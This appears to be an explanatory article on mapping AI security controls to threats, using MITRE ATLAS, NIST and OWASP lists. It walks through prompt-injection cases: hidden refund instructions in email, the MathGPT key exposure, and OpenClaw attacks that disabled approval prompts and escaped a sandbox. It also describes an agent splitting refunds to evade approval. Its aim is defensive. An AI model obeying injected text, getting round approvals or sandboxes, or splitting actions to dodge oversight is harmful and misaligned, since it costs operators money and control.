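# Mapping AI Security and Safety Controls to Threats, and Finding the Gaps

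## Threats, controls and the coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table in which an organization matches the ways its AI system could cause harm (threats) to the measures it has taken to stop them (controls). The rows are threats, and the columns are either controls or the parts of the system where controls act. Each cell records which control, if any, addresses the threat in that row. People read the table mainly to find empty cells and to see what percentage of the threats have a control.

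The practice comes from conventional computer security. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do when they break into computers and networks. ATT&CK groups its entries under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals (getting in, stealing passwords, moving data out). Under each tactic it lists techniques, the specific ways to reach that goal. The catalogue can be laid out as a grid with a column for each tactic, and defenders began colouring techniques green if they could detect or block them and red if they could not. Security teams call the result a heat map, and MITRE provides a free tool, ATT&CK Navigator, for drawing one.

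MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the ATT&CK grid for business networks as of October 2026, but only 44 mitigations, so one mitigation often has to cover many techniques. For attacks on AI systems, organizations can take their rows from ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue, or from the Top 10 lists of OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The matrix below uses the parts of the defender's own system as columns, instead of the attacker's goals used in an ATT&CK heat map, so that a part with no protection shows up as an empty column.

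### Four terms and one fraudulent email

Suppose an online retailer runs a software agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Someone emails about a late parcel and adds an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund £400 to their own card.

A *threat* is a way an attacker, an accident or the model's own behaviour could lead a system to cause harm. Here, an outsider could obtain money by hiding instructions in an email. A *vulnerability* is a weakness the threat depends on. The retailer has two vulnerabilities. The model reads the customer's email and the retailer's instructions as one stream of text, and the refund function pays whatever amount the model enters. *Risk* also takes likelihood and damage into account. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US standards agency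 NIST, treats risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. A *control* is a technical or organizational measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat.

Some invented figures show how these terms differ. If twenty such emails arrive in a year and a quarter of them work, the retailer loses 20 × 0.25 × £400 = £2,000. The retailer then adds a control that requires a member of staff to approve every refund above £50. The threat remains and the model is as easy to fool as before, but the same five successes now cost at most £250, assuming staff turn down the larger requests. An attacker who learns of the limit may ask for £49 and write more often, which would push the loss back up. Lists in real use often confuse these terms. For instance, "no logging" is a missing control, so it does not belong in a column of threats.

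The definition of a threat used here is broader than in most security taxonomies. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Incident responders have to deal with those failures too, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies adopted during 2026 in place of "AI".) A matrix that lists only attackers would also omit "control incidents", which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

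### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Security practice sorts controls by when they act. A preventive control stops the harm; for example, the order-lookup function shows an order only to its buyer. A detective control raises an alarm during or after the harm, such as an alert when an order is refunded a second time. A corrective control limits or undoes the damage. For example, staff might reverse a payment, suspend the agent or restore a clean copy of its documents. Detective controls depend on corrective ones because someone has to respond to the alarm. The ten practices in the guide by NIST, NSA and CISA follow roughly this order, through five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

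Some measures prevent some losses and only limit others. The retailer's approval limit prevents a fraudulent £400 refund but only limits the loss from a series of £49 refunds.

Many controls that organizations now apply to agents come from older security practice. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions least privilege (giving each component only the access its job requires) and zero trust (checking every request wherever it comes from). It also mentions newer measures, including the instruction hierarchy, in which a model gives the operator's instructions priority over text from less trusted sources.

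### Agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. An application combines the model with software that places a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. With *retrieval*, the software also searches a store of documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the model's input, so that the model can quote this month's returns policy without having been trained on it. *Tools* are functions the model can call by writing out a name and some values, for example to look up order 1183 or refund £20. In an *agent*, the software prompts the model, carries out the tool call the model writes, puts the result into the next prompt and repeats this loop until the task is done.

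A language model receives everything through one input, and prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places text where the model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They separate direct injection, where the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect injection, where a third party plants the text in something the model will read later. Their examples of indirect injection include an email that makes an assistant forward a user's messages to the attacker, and one that makes it send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's address book.

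The retailer's white-on-white email is a direct attack if the customer counts as the user, but an indirect one if the agent works for the staff who own the inbox. The distinction matters in practice because the wording of a message may not show that it is an attack. "Refund order 1183 to the card ending 4402" is a routine request when the buyer sends it and theft when a stranger does, and a filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish the two.

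*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that indirect prompt injection is widely considered the main security threat to agents, but argues that defences and benchmarks wrongly treat injection as a uniform threat. Its taxonomy has nine dimensions, including the task the user authorized, the tools available, the system's trust policy and any state it retains. On that view, a matrix with one tick in a single "prompt injection" row may hide several attacks that the ticked control does not address.

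No defence available in early 2025 fully prevented prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues list training methods, detectors and ways of marking untrusted text, and find that none protects against every attacker technique. They suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and restrict what the model can then do, as the £50 limit does.

### NIST's classes of attack

NIST issued a draft of its next taxonomy for comment on November 9, 2026. In it, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, build on the earlier editions and arrange attacks by type of machine learning, by stage of the system's life, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The emphasis has moved to agents. NIST (2026) announced a new index of attacks on agentic systems, meant to let readers refer to single entries precisely, and comments close on December 18. The March 2025 edition,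 on which the draft builds, has these main classes for generative AI:

- *Availability breakdown*: the attacker disrupts other people's access to the system. An email might set the retailer's agent a long, pointless task.
- *Integrity violation*: the attacker makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants, such as an undeserved refund.
- *Privacy compromise*: the attacker obtains restricted information, whether about the model or from the records it can reach.
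- *Misuse enablement*: the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on use, for example to have a support agent write malware.
- *Supply chain attack*: the harm enters through something the organization took from outside, such as a third party's model with a hidden trigger.

The first four classes describe the attacker's goals, and the last describes a route of attack. Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by whether the attacker needs control of the training data, the model's parameters or the documents the model reads when running, or only needs to be able to send it queries. This helps a company that rents its model separate the attacks aimed at it from those aimed at its supplier. Anyone with an email account can send the retailer's agent a query, but tampering with the training data would mostly be an attack on the retailer's supplier.

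One technique can serve several goals, so the 2025 index lists indirect prompt injection three times, under availability, integrity and privacy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agentic systems, instead assigns each attack to exactly one of eight classes, according to the mechanism that decides the outcome. The classes include prompt injection, memory and retrieval poisoning, and attacks through tools. Both schemes are reasonable, but they give different numbers of rows for the same system, so any percentage of rows covered will depend on which scheme is used.

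### The support agent's matrix

A retailer might start from a general table like the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists where each threat to agents enters and a main mitigation for it. For indirect injection, the entry points include tool outputs and retrieved text, and the mitigations include sanitizing outputs and scoring sources for trust. The retailer then has to replace these entries with its own threats and the controls it has chosen.

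Its agent has five layers. Email intake receives and screens messages. The model reads them, together with its system prompt. The retrieval store holds policy pages and answers from a public customer forum. The tools look up orders and issue refunds, and monitoring consists of logs, alerts and the staff who watch them. The retailer lists five threats:

1. *Injected refund*: hidden instructions in an email obtain money that the retailer does not owe.
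2. *Order disclosure*: a stranger persuades the agent to reveal a customer's order and address.
3. *Poisoned answer*: someone plants a forum post that leads the agent to send customers to a fraudulent website.
4. *Mistaken refund*: with no attacker involved, the agent misreads an order and refunds £180 in place of £18.
5. *Split refunds*: to avoid waiting for approval, the agent breaks one large refund into several below the limit, though nobody told it to.

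| Threat | Email intake | Model | Retrieval store | Tools | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected refund | Injection filter | Instruction to treat email as data | | Approval limit | |
| Order disclosure | | | | Identity check | |
| Poisoned answer | | | | | |
| Mistaken refund | | | | Approval limit | |
| Split refunds | | | | | Repeat-refund alert |

Five controls fill six cells because the approval limit appears twice. One could argue for another entry or two; for example, the repeat-refund alert might also catch some injected refunds. The row for the poisoned answer and the column for the retrieval store are blank.

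The *coverage fraction* is the number of threats with at least one control, divided by the number of threats listed. Here it is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Each row with a control counts once, so three controls against injected refunds count the same as one against disclosure. Counting filled cells instead would give 6 ÷ 25, or 24%, which is a poor measure because many cells don't need a control. For example, email intake needs no control against accidental refunds because they don't begin there.

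The retailer chooses which threats to count in the denominator, so it can raise its coverage without reducing the agent's exposure. Suppose it follows the NIST index and splits the injection row into three, for refunds, leaked data and wasted computing time, and enters the injection filter against each. Coverage rises to 6 ÷ 7, about 86%. If it instead deletes the poisoned answer from the original list, coverage rises to 100%.

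### Claimed, deployed and tested coverage

The 80% also depends on what "has a control" means. *Claimed coverage* is the share of listed threats for which the organization names a control. *Deployed coverage* is the share for which a named control is running in the system being assessed. *Tested coverage* is the share for which a running control has stopped or detected a trial attack or, for threats without an attacker, a staged failure. Each definition adds a condition to the one before, so for the same list of threats, tested coverage can't be higher than deployed coverage, and deployed coverage can't be higher than claimed coverage.

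Suppose an engineer checks the retailer's system against its matrix and finds that the repeat-refund alert is in the design document but nobody switched it on, so deployed coverage is 3 ÷ 5. Testers then send the agent twenty emails with hidden instructions, and the filter stops seventeen. They also request a stranger's order from a forged address, and the agent reveals it because the identity check trusts the sender line. They run out of time before staging a mistaken refund.

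| Threat | Claimed | Deployed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected refund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order disclosure | Yes | Yes | No: the check failed |
| Poisoned answer | No | No | No |
| Mistaken refund | Yes | Yes | No: nobody tried |
| Split refunds | Yes | No: alert switched off | No |
| **Coverage** | **80%** | **60%** | **20%** |

The same agent, in the same week, scores 80%, 60% or 20%, depending on the definition of coverage. Even the 20% figure can mislead. It counts injected refunds as tested, although three of the twenty emails got through, because the definition requires only a running control that has stopped a trial. It also gives no credit for two other controls that ran. The retailer knows that one of them, its identity check, fails, but the other, its approval limit, may work perfectly well against mistaken refunds.

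## MITRE ATLAS: coverage counted by attack technique

An organization that wants more rows than the retailer's five, with names that outsiders recognize, can take them from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, MITRE began the catalogue with Microsoft and others in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It had 30 techniques and 13 case studies when MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). The July 2026 release has 101 techniques.

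### Entries and links

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a grid on a website and as a structured text file that programs can read. The July 2026 file from MITRE (2026) has five main kinds of entry:

- *Tactics* are the attacker's goals, as in ATT&CK. There are 16, and 14 of them have counterparts there. The other two are AI Model Access (getting some level of access to a model, from sending it queries to knowing its internals) and AI Attack Staging (preparing the attack, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on).
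- *Techniques* are the methods, again as in ATT&CK.
- *Sub-techniques* are narrower versions of a technique. There are 77.
- *Mitigations* are MITRE's term for controls. Their identifiers run from M0000 to M0036.
- *Case studies* are records of single attacks, which MITRE breaks into steps and labels with techniques.

In ATLAS, an *achieves* link runs from a technique to its tactic, and a *specializes* link runs from a sub-technique to its parent technique. A *mitigates* link runs from a mitigation to a technique and includes a sentence on how the mitigation is supposed to help. A team building a coverage matrix from ATLAS relies mostly on the *mitigates* links.

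Some techniques appear under more than one tactic. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to call its tools, is listed under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. The 101 techniques therefore take up 111 squares on the grid, so a team that counts coloured squares will count some techniques two or three times.

Covering every ATLAS technique isn't a sensible goal, because defenders can do little about many of the eighteen in Reconnaissance and Resource Development. These two categories mostly describe what attackers do before they interact with the target, such as reading papers by its engineers.

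### Prompt injection and its mitigations

Prompt injection is technique T0051, under the Execution tactic. It has three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered. In a triggered injection, the planted instructions take effect only when a later event or user action sets them off. At least seven mitigations link to T0051:

| Mitigation | How it is supposed to help | Also links to each sub-technique? |
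|---|---|---|
| Access controls on the running model | Keep attackers from submitting prompts | No |
| Guardrails | Block harmful inputs | No |
| Guidelines | Tell the model to refuse unsafe inputs | No |
| Model alignment | Steer the model away from unsafe prompts and responses | No |
| Telemetry logging | Help staff identify unsafe prompts | Yes |
| Validation | Check what passes through the agent's components | Yes |
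| Staged attacks | Reveal weaknesses for the team to fix | Yes |

The retailer has two of these. Its injection filter is a guardrail, and its instruction to treat email as data is a guideline. Access controls are of little use to it because anyone can send it an email. Logging detects an attack but doesn't stop it, and a staged attack only helps if somebody fixes the weaknesses it exposes. The same link type therefore covers prevention, detection and testing, so a team that ticks the row for any linked mitigation could tick it because it keeps logs, even if nobody reads them.

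The retailer's best protection, its £50 approval limit, isn't in this list. The limit is a form of what MITRE calls Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, which MITRE links to AI Agent Tool Invocation and not to prompt injection. That is reasonable, since the limit doesn't stop the injection, but someone who reads only the prompt injection row would miss the control that limits the loss.

The last column of the table also affects scoring, because a team that scores indirect injection as a separate row has to decide whether that row inherits the parent technique's mitigations. A guardrail counts as coverage for indirect injection only if the row inherits them. Otherwise, a company with only a guardrail covers prompt injection but none of its three forms.

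One case study of this kind of attack is MathGPT, a public web application that answered maths questions. It used the language model GPT-3 to turn each question into Python code, ran the code and displayed the answer. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp used prompts that overrode the application's instructions and got it to run code that exposed its GPT-3 key. Stumpp also carried out a denial-of-service attack. After Stumpp reported the flaws, the developers began filtering certain prompts and replaced the key. The filter fits the guardrail entry in the table, but the table has no entry for replacing the key, which is a corrective control.

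### Maturity levels

In release 5.0.0, dated September 2025, MITRE added a field for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. It has three levels:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack that the defenders have authorized) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

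The levels don't measure how hard a technique is or how much damage it does. In the July 2026 data, searching preprint repositories for a target's research is rated Demonstrated, while searching journals is rated only Feasible, even though it is no harder.

The ATLAS website lets readers filter the grid by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents this as a way to prioritize. Filtering can change a coverage score a lot. Suppose a team has controls for 65 of the 101 techniques, including 27 of the 30 Realized techniques. (These figures are invented.) It can report 64% coverage overall or 90% coverage of Realized techniques. The second number may be more useful to a small team, as long as the team says which one it is reporting.

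Maturity is a weak guide to likelihood, though. One incident is enough for the top level, and the field doesn't record how often attackers use a technique. A technique's level also depends on what people publish. MITRE classes 12 of the first 17 case studies as exercises and 5 as incidents, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. The incidents include a fraud in which two people got past a Shanghai tax office's facial recognition and collected $77 million. The exercises are mostly the work of security companies and academics, who choose targets for their own reasons and publish what they find. Criminals have less reason to publish, so a technique they use quietly could stay at Feasible or be missing from ATLAS.

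### Marking coverage on the matrix

MITRE offers an ATLAS version of its Navigator tool, which saves a team's marked-up grid as a *layer* file. Combining the definitions of coverage from the previous section with the advice in CyberDefenders' guide and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), the process goes roughly like this:

1. Record which ATLAS release the team is using.
2. List every AI system in production, including features that run on another company's model.
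3. For each system, strike out the techniques that can't apply and write down why. MITRE labels techniques by platform (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or enterprise), which helps. A company that rents a model can also set aside many attacks on training, though it then depends on its supplier to handle them.
4. For each remaining technique, read the linked mitigations and note which of the organization's own controls are examples of them.
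5. Mark whether the coverage of each technique is claimed, deployed or tested.
6. Colour the grid and divide the marked techniques by those that remain.

Suppose the retailer does this and keeps only four techniques. (A real team would keep many more.)

| ATLAS technique | Control | Running? | Stopped a trial attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Injection filter | Yes | Yes |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Approval limit | Yes | Nobody tried |
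| Data from AI Services | Identity check | Yes | No |
| Poisoning of a retrieval store | None | No | No |

Claimed and deployed coverage are both 75%, and tested coverage is 25%. Against the retailer's own list of threats, the same controls had 80% claimed, 60% deployed and 20% tested coverage.

A team can also compare its grid with past attacks. Since July 2022, MITRE (2022) has supplied layers that highlight the techniques in each case study. The team can overlay one of these on its own layer to see at which steps of the attack it would have had a control.

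A yes-or-no mark doesn't show how well a control works. For ATT&CK, ServiceNow's *Technique mitigation coverage definitions* (2026) instead grades each technique by percentage. A grade of "poor" means that the organization's controls prevent the attack in 1 to 20% of scenarios. The retailer's filter, which stopped 17 emails out of 20, would rank well above one that stopped a single email. But the grade still depends on which scenarios the team tried.

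An attacker can usually carry out a technique in several ways, and a control may stop only some of them. The retailer's filter, for instance, may catch an instruction written in white text in an email but miss the same instruction inside an attached image. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research programme with private partners, used technique descriptions and examples, an existing library of attack tests, and a language model to help identify the separate ways of carrying out each ATT&CK technique. Teams can then check their detection against each of these ways, not just against the technique's name.

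### What happens when the catalogue grows

Release 5.0.0 had 66 techniques. Release 5.1.0 followed in November 2025 with 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the July 2026 release has 101. Suppose a team had a control for every technique in release 5.0.0 and has changed nothing since:

| Release | Techniques | Techniques with a control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 | 66 | 66 | 100% |
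| 5.1.0 | 84 | 66 | 79% |
| July 2026 | 101 | 66 | 65% |

The team's score has fallen by about a third, although none of its controls has got worse. The table assumes that MITRE kept all 66 old entries, which may not be quite right. The identifiers T0019, T0058 and T0104 are missing from the July data, so MITRE has probably merged or dropped some entries.

The table also assumes that none of the team's controls help against the new techniques, which is pessimistic. For example, a rule that staff must approve every risky tool call would help against a newly listed way to abuse tools. If existing controls already covered 9 of the 18 techniques added between 5.0.0 and 5.1.0, coverage would be 75 ÷ 84, or 89%. So 79% is a lower bound until someone reviews the new rows.

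Teams that use ATT&CK also face this problem. In *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, Bergeron and Robbins (2025) note that tools and mappings built on ATT&CK are usually tied to the version that was current when they were made, while MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year. ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026, as Cunningham and Dotter report, so its users have to check more often. When reporting progress, it is sensible to keep the old denominator and list new techniques separately as unreviewed. For example, "66 of 66 on release 5.0.0, with 18 new techniques to review" is clearer than reporting a fall to 79%.

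People count ATLAS techniques differently even for a single release. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170, while Expel gives 101. EC-Council's figure appears to include sub-techniques, since CyberDefenders puts the May 2026 release at about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. By July, new sub-techniques had raised the total to 178, while the number of techniques stayed the same. Over those two months, coverage would have fallen only for teams that count sub-techniques.

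### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own devices, where it can run commands, handle files and send messages without constant supervision. On February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases reported over the previous two weeks:

- *Exposed control interfaces (January 25).* A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read credentials for connected applications, and used the chat interface to gain full control of the container in which the agent ran.
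- *A poisoned skill (January 26).* Researchers hid a malicious prompt in an add-on, or "skill", and shared it on a public registry as a proof of concept. By exploiting flaws in the registry they made the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- *A one-click takeover (February 1).* A researcher built a web page that took over the victim's computer within milliseconds of a click on a link.
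- *Remote control through a web page (February 3).* Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid instructions in a web page that made the agent run a script. The script then planted lasting instructions in its future system prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

Researchers found or built all four, so they show what was possible and not what criminals were doing.

MITRE's team matched the behaviour in each case to ATLAS techniques and drew the resulting attack paths as one graph. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, a third-party presentation of MITRE's record, divides one of these cases into nine steps under five tactics. The victim's click ran a script that stole an access token for the agent's control server. The script used the token to turn off the prompt that asks users to approve dangerous commands, then to move the agent out of its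 sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and onto the host computer. A coverage matrix drawn up beforehand could have listed the prompt and the sandbox as separate controls, even though one stolen token was enough to disable both.

The graph was meant to find recurring techniques, and the common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The idea is that a control on one technique interrupts every attack path that passes through it, so a team with limited time should start with the techniques that many paths share.

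This is a useful way to choose which empty cell to fill first, but a frequent technique isn't necessarily one that attackers need. The one-click takeover used a stolen token, not prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injection would not have stopped it. To show that a technique is a chokepoint, a team would need to check that attackers have no way around it, and four cases involving one product can't establish that.

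### Techniques with no mitigation

The table of techniques and mitigations in MITRE's report on OpenClaw lists the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques: Malicious Link, Escape to Host (breaking out of the sandbox) and Modify AI Agent Configuration. The last is one of the chokepoints, where MITRE thought a control would help most, but MITRE had no mitigation for it.

By July 2026 MITRE had added a mitigation for the technique Modify AI Agent Configuration. It advises teams to attempt unauthorized changes to an agent's settings, then improve access controls, approvals and monitoring based on the results. This is good advice, but it leaves the choice of control to the team. MITRE links none of the 17 mitigations numbered M0020 to M0036, many of which deal with agents, to the techniques Malicious Link or Escape to Host, but it links at least 12 mitigations to AI Agent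 Tool Invocation.

Any team can run this check on a new release by taking the full list of techniques, removing those that "mitigates" links point to and looking at what remains. The result depends partly on whether sub-techniques inherit links from their parents. For example, Malicious Link is a sub-technique of User Execution, which is linked to a mitigation called the AI bill of materials. This inventory of a system's components would do little to stop someone clicking a link.

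A technique may have a defence even when MITRE links no mitigation to it. OpenClaw's developers could, for example, require a password to change the approval settings, whether or not MITRE lists that measure. The links also vary between MITRE's own publications. The OpenClaw report lists six mitigations for AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious content in an agent's memory or conversation. The July data links only one of the six, Memory Hardening, to that technique. A team that scores itself by how many linked mitigations it has in place could get quite different results from the two sources.

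### Criticisms of ATLAS

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing frameworks each cover only part of the problem. They rate ATLAS on seven dimensions, giving it a "yes" for AI security, "partial" for the AI lifecycle and supply chains, and "no" for content safety, multi-agent systems and tools, multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) and unified integration. They rate Cisco's own framework as covering all seven.

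Cisco chose the dimensions and graded its own work, so the comparison isn't neutral. Two of the ratings also look too harsh. ATLAS had included attacks through agents' tools since September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. Its early case studies include two attacks on facial recognition, so it was never limited to text. The "no" for content safety is fairer. Chang and colleagues list 25 categories of harmful content that a model might receive or produce, whereas ATLAS is organized around attackers' techniques. Cisco's list aims to be broader than ATLAS but has just 40 techniques (and 112 sub-techniques), so the number of rows is a poor measure of scope.

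A more basic objection is that ATLAS covers only attacks that people have already documented, so an organization with 100% coverage could still fall to the first attack of a new kind. This limit does keep the catalogue manageable, since a list of every conceivable attack would be endless and hard to prioritize. The Feasible level also includes techniques that have only worked in a laboratory, and monthly releases shorten the delay in adding new attacks, but someone still has to find and publish an attack before it can enter the catalogue.

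The ATLAS mitigations may frustrate auditors because they are not a control standard. In its fact sheet, MITRE describes them as "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can prevent an attack from succeeding. "Guardrails", for example, could mean a list of banned words or a separately trained detector, and MITRE sets no minimum standard for either. Some newer entries are more concrete. One is to limit an agent's iterations, tool calls, running time and spending, which an auditor could check. CyberDefenders defends the general approach, saying that ATLAS describes what attackers do, not which controls to buy. Organizations that need auditable requirements can map ATLAS to a control catalogue.

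ATLAS also assumes an adversary, usually an outsider. Nearly all of its tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is trying to" or similar words. It covers accidents only where an attacker can exploit them. For example, it includes a technique in which an attacker looks for things a model tends to make up, but it has no row for a model that misleads a customer with no attacker involved. This is a deliberate limit for a security catalogue, and a team can add its own rows for accidents and for the model's own behaviour.

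Two of the retailer's five threats, the mistaken refund and the split refunds, involve no attacker and so have no ATLAS technique. The control for split refunds was the repeat-refund alert, which nobody had switched on. Leaving split refunds out of the ATLAS score hides that failure and raises deployed coverage from 60% to 75%.

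## The OWASP lists: coverage counted by risk category

A matrix built from OWASP's list for language model applications has ten rows, compared with 101 for ATLAS. Each row is a *risk category*, a broad kind of failure such as disclosing private data or running up unlimited costs. Some categories cover failures with no attacker, so the matrix can include the retailer's mistaken refund and split refunds, which have no ATLAS technique.

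### What a Top 10 is for

OWASP writes its Top 10 lists to make developers aware of the main risks in a type of software. The best known covers web applications. The list for language model applications first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) published the third edition on August 3, 2026. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the project that produces the list, write in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that organizations use it to decide which risks get a control, a test case or a line in an audit.

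The Top 10 describes risks and suggests mitigations, but it is not an audit standard, because it doesn't give auditors requirements or a way to decide whether a system meets them. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, notes that OWASP presents its documents as awareness and guidance, and that they have no legal force. Auditors and corporate customers often treat them as a baseline anyway. If a supplier says it "covers the OWASP Top 10", the customer learns that it has something in place for each category, but not how well any of it works. For web applications, OWASP also publishes a much longer list of controls to verify, and for AI it has a testing guide.

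### The August 2026 list

| 2026 | Category | What goes wrong | 2025 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Something the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data through a channel that nobody authorized. | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job needs, so its errors do damage. | 6 | Up 3 |
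| 4 | Supply chain | The organization uses an outside model, dataset or software package that is faulty or malicious. | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model, which builds the harmful behaviour in. | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model. | 10 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model gives a wrong answer that is credible enough for a person or program to act on. | 9 | Up 2 |
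| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider learns instructions or settings that the application gives the model but hides from users. | 7 | Down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the similarity search that selects stored text for the model. | 8 | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it, for example by running it as code. | 5 | Down 5 |

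Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, and excessive agency rose by three. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) mistakenly calls excessive agency the "biggest climb on the list", although the same article shows unbounded consumption moving from tenth to sixth.

A better reason to single out excessive agency is that Lambros and Wilson describe it as the one clear mover. OWASP based the order on a practitioner vote combined with incident records, and Lambros and Wilson find that this evidence can't establish the order of many neighbouring entries. They sort the ten into three tiers, and excessive agency entered the middle one (places three to five). They treat the last four places as tied, so on their reading improper output handling fell from fifth to somewhere between seventh and tenth, a drop of two to five places. Misinformation may have risen by two places or fallen by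 one.

Practitioners disagree about whether excessive agency deserves its higher rank, according to views collected by the software-security company ReversingLabs. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise to changes in how organizations use AI. He says most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. But OWASP's category concerns agency beyond what a job requires. A repair agent that needs to change code would not have excessive agency for that reason alone, although it might if it could also issue refunds.

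The ranks don't affect a coverage fraction, since each category counts for a tenth. The codes can cause confusion, though, because OWASP numbers its categories by rank, and eight of the ten codes changed meaning between the 2025 and 2026 editions. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. If the retailer filed its approval limit under "LLM06" last year, someone reading the matrix with the 2026 list would wrongly conclude that the retailer has a control on computing costs and none on excessive agency. Respan advises recording the edition with every code. This matters even for recent work, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared in October and uses the 2025 codes.

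### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The 2025 list included system prompt leakage, in which an attacker gets a model to reveal the developer's standing instructions. The 2026 edition replaces it with *hidden context exposure*, which covers everything the application puts into the model's input without showing it to the user. Besides the system prompt, this includes retrieved policy documents, workflow rules and tool schemas (descriptions of the functions a model can call and the values they take).

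OWASP broadened the category because attackers can learn from more than the system prompt. Invicti explains that the new entry treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks worse. For example, if the retailer's agent reveals its £50 limit, whether from its system prompt or from the description of the refund tool, an attacker knows to ask for £49. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) reports on research at Akamai, an internet company that sells a product to detect probing for such information. Across more than 170 real AI assistants, the researchers found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal its tools, limits and sources.

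OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context. According to SC Media, a security news outlet that produced its article with OWASP, developers should keep passwords and access tokens out of that context and never rely on it as the only control on who may do what. The retailer's limit meets this test if the refund software enforces it, but not if it is only a sentence in the system prompt.

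The broader category also means that a control ticked as covering the 2025 version may cover only part of the 2026 one. For example, a filter that blocks replies quoting the system prompt directly addressed the 2025 category, but it only partly addresses the 2026 one because an attacker can still ask the agent which tools it has.

### The model as component and the model as actor

OWASP now has separate lists for two roles a model can have. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers the model as a *component*, which does one job inside an application, such as summarizing a customer's email for staff. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers the model as an *actor*, which can call tools, carry memory from one session to the next and affect other systems.

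The agentic list came out in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the project had already written about excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper into agent security. The descriptions here are based on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025).

| Code | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective. |
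| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent misuses or leaks the credentials it works with. |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plugin or other agent alters its behaviour. |
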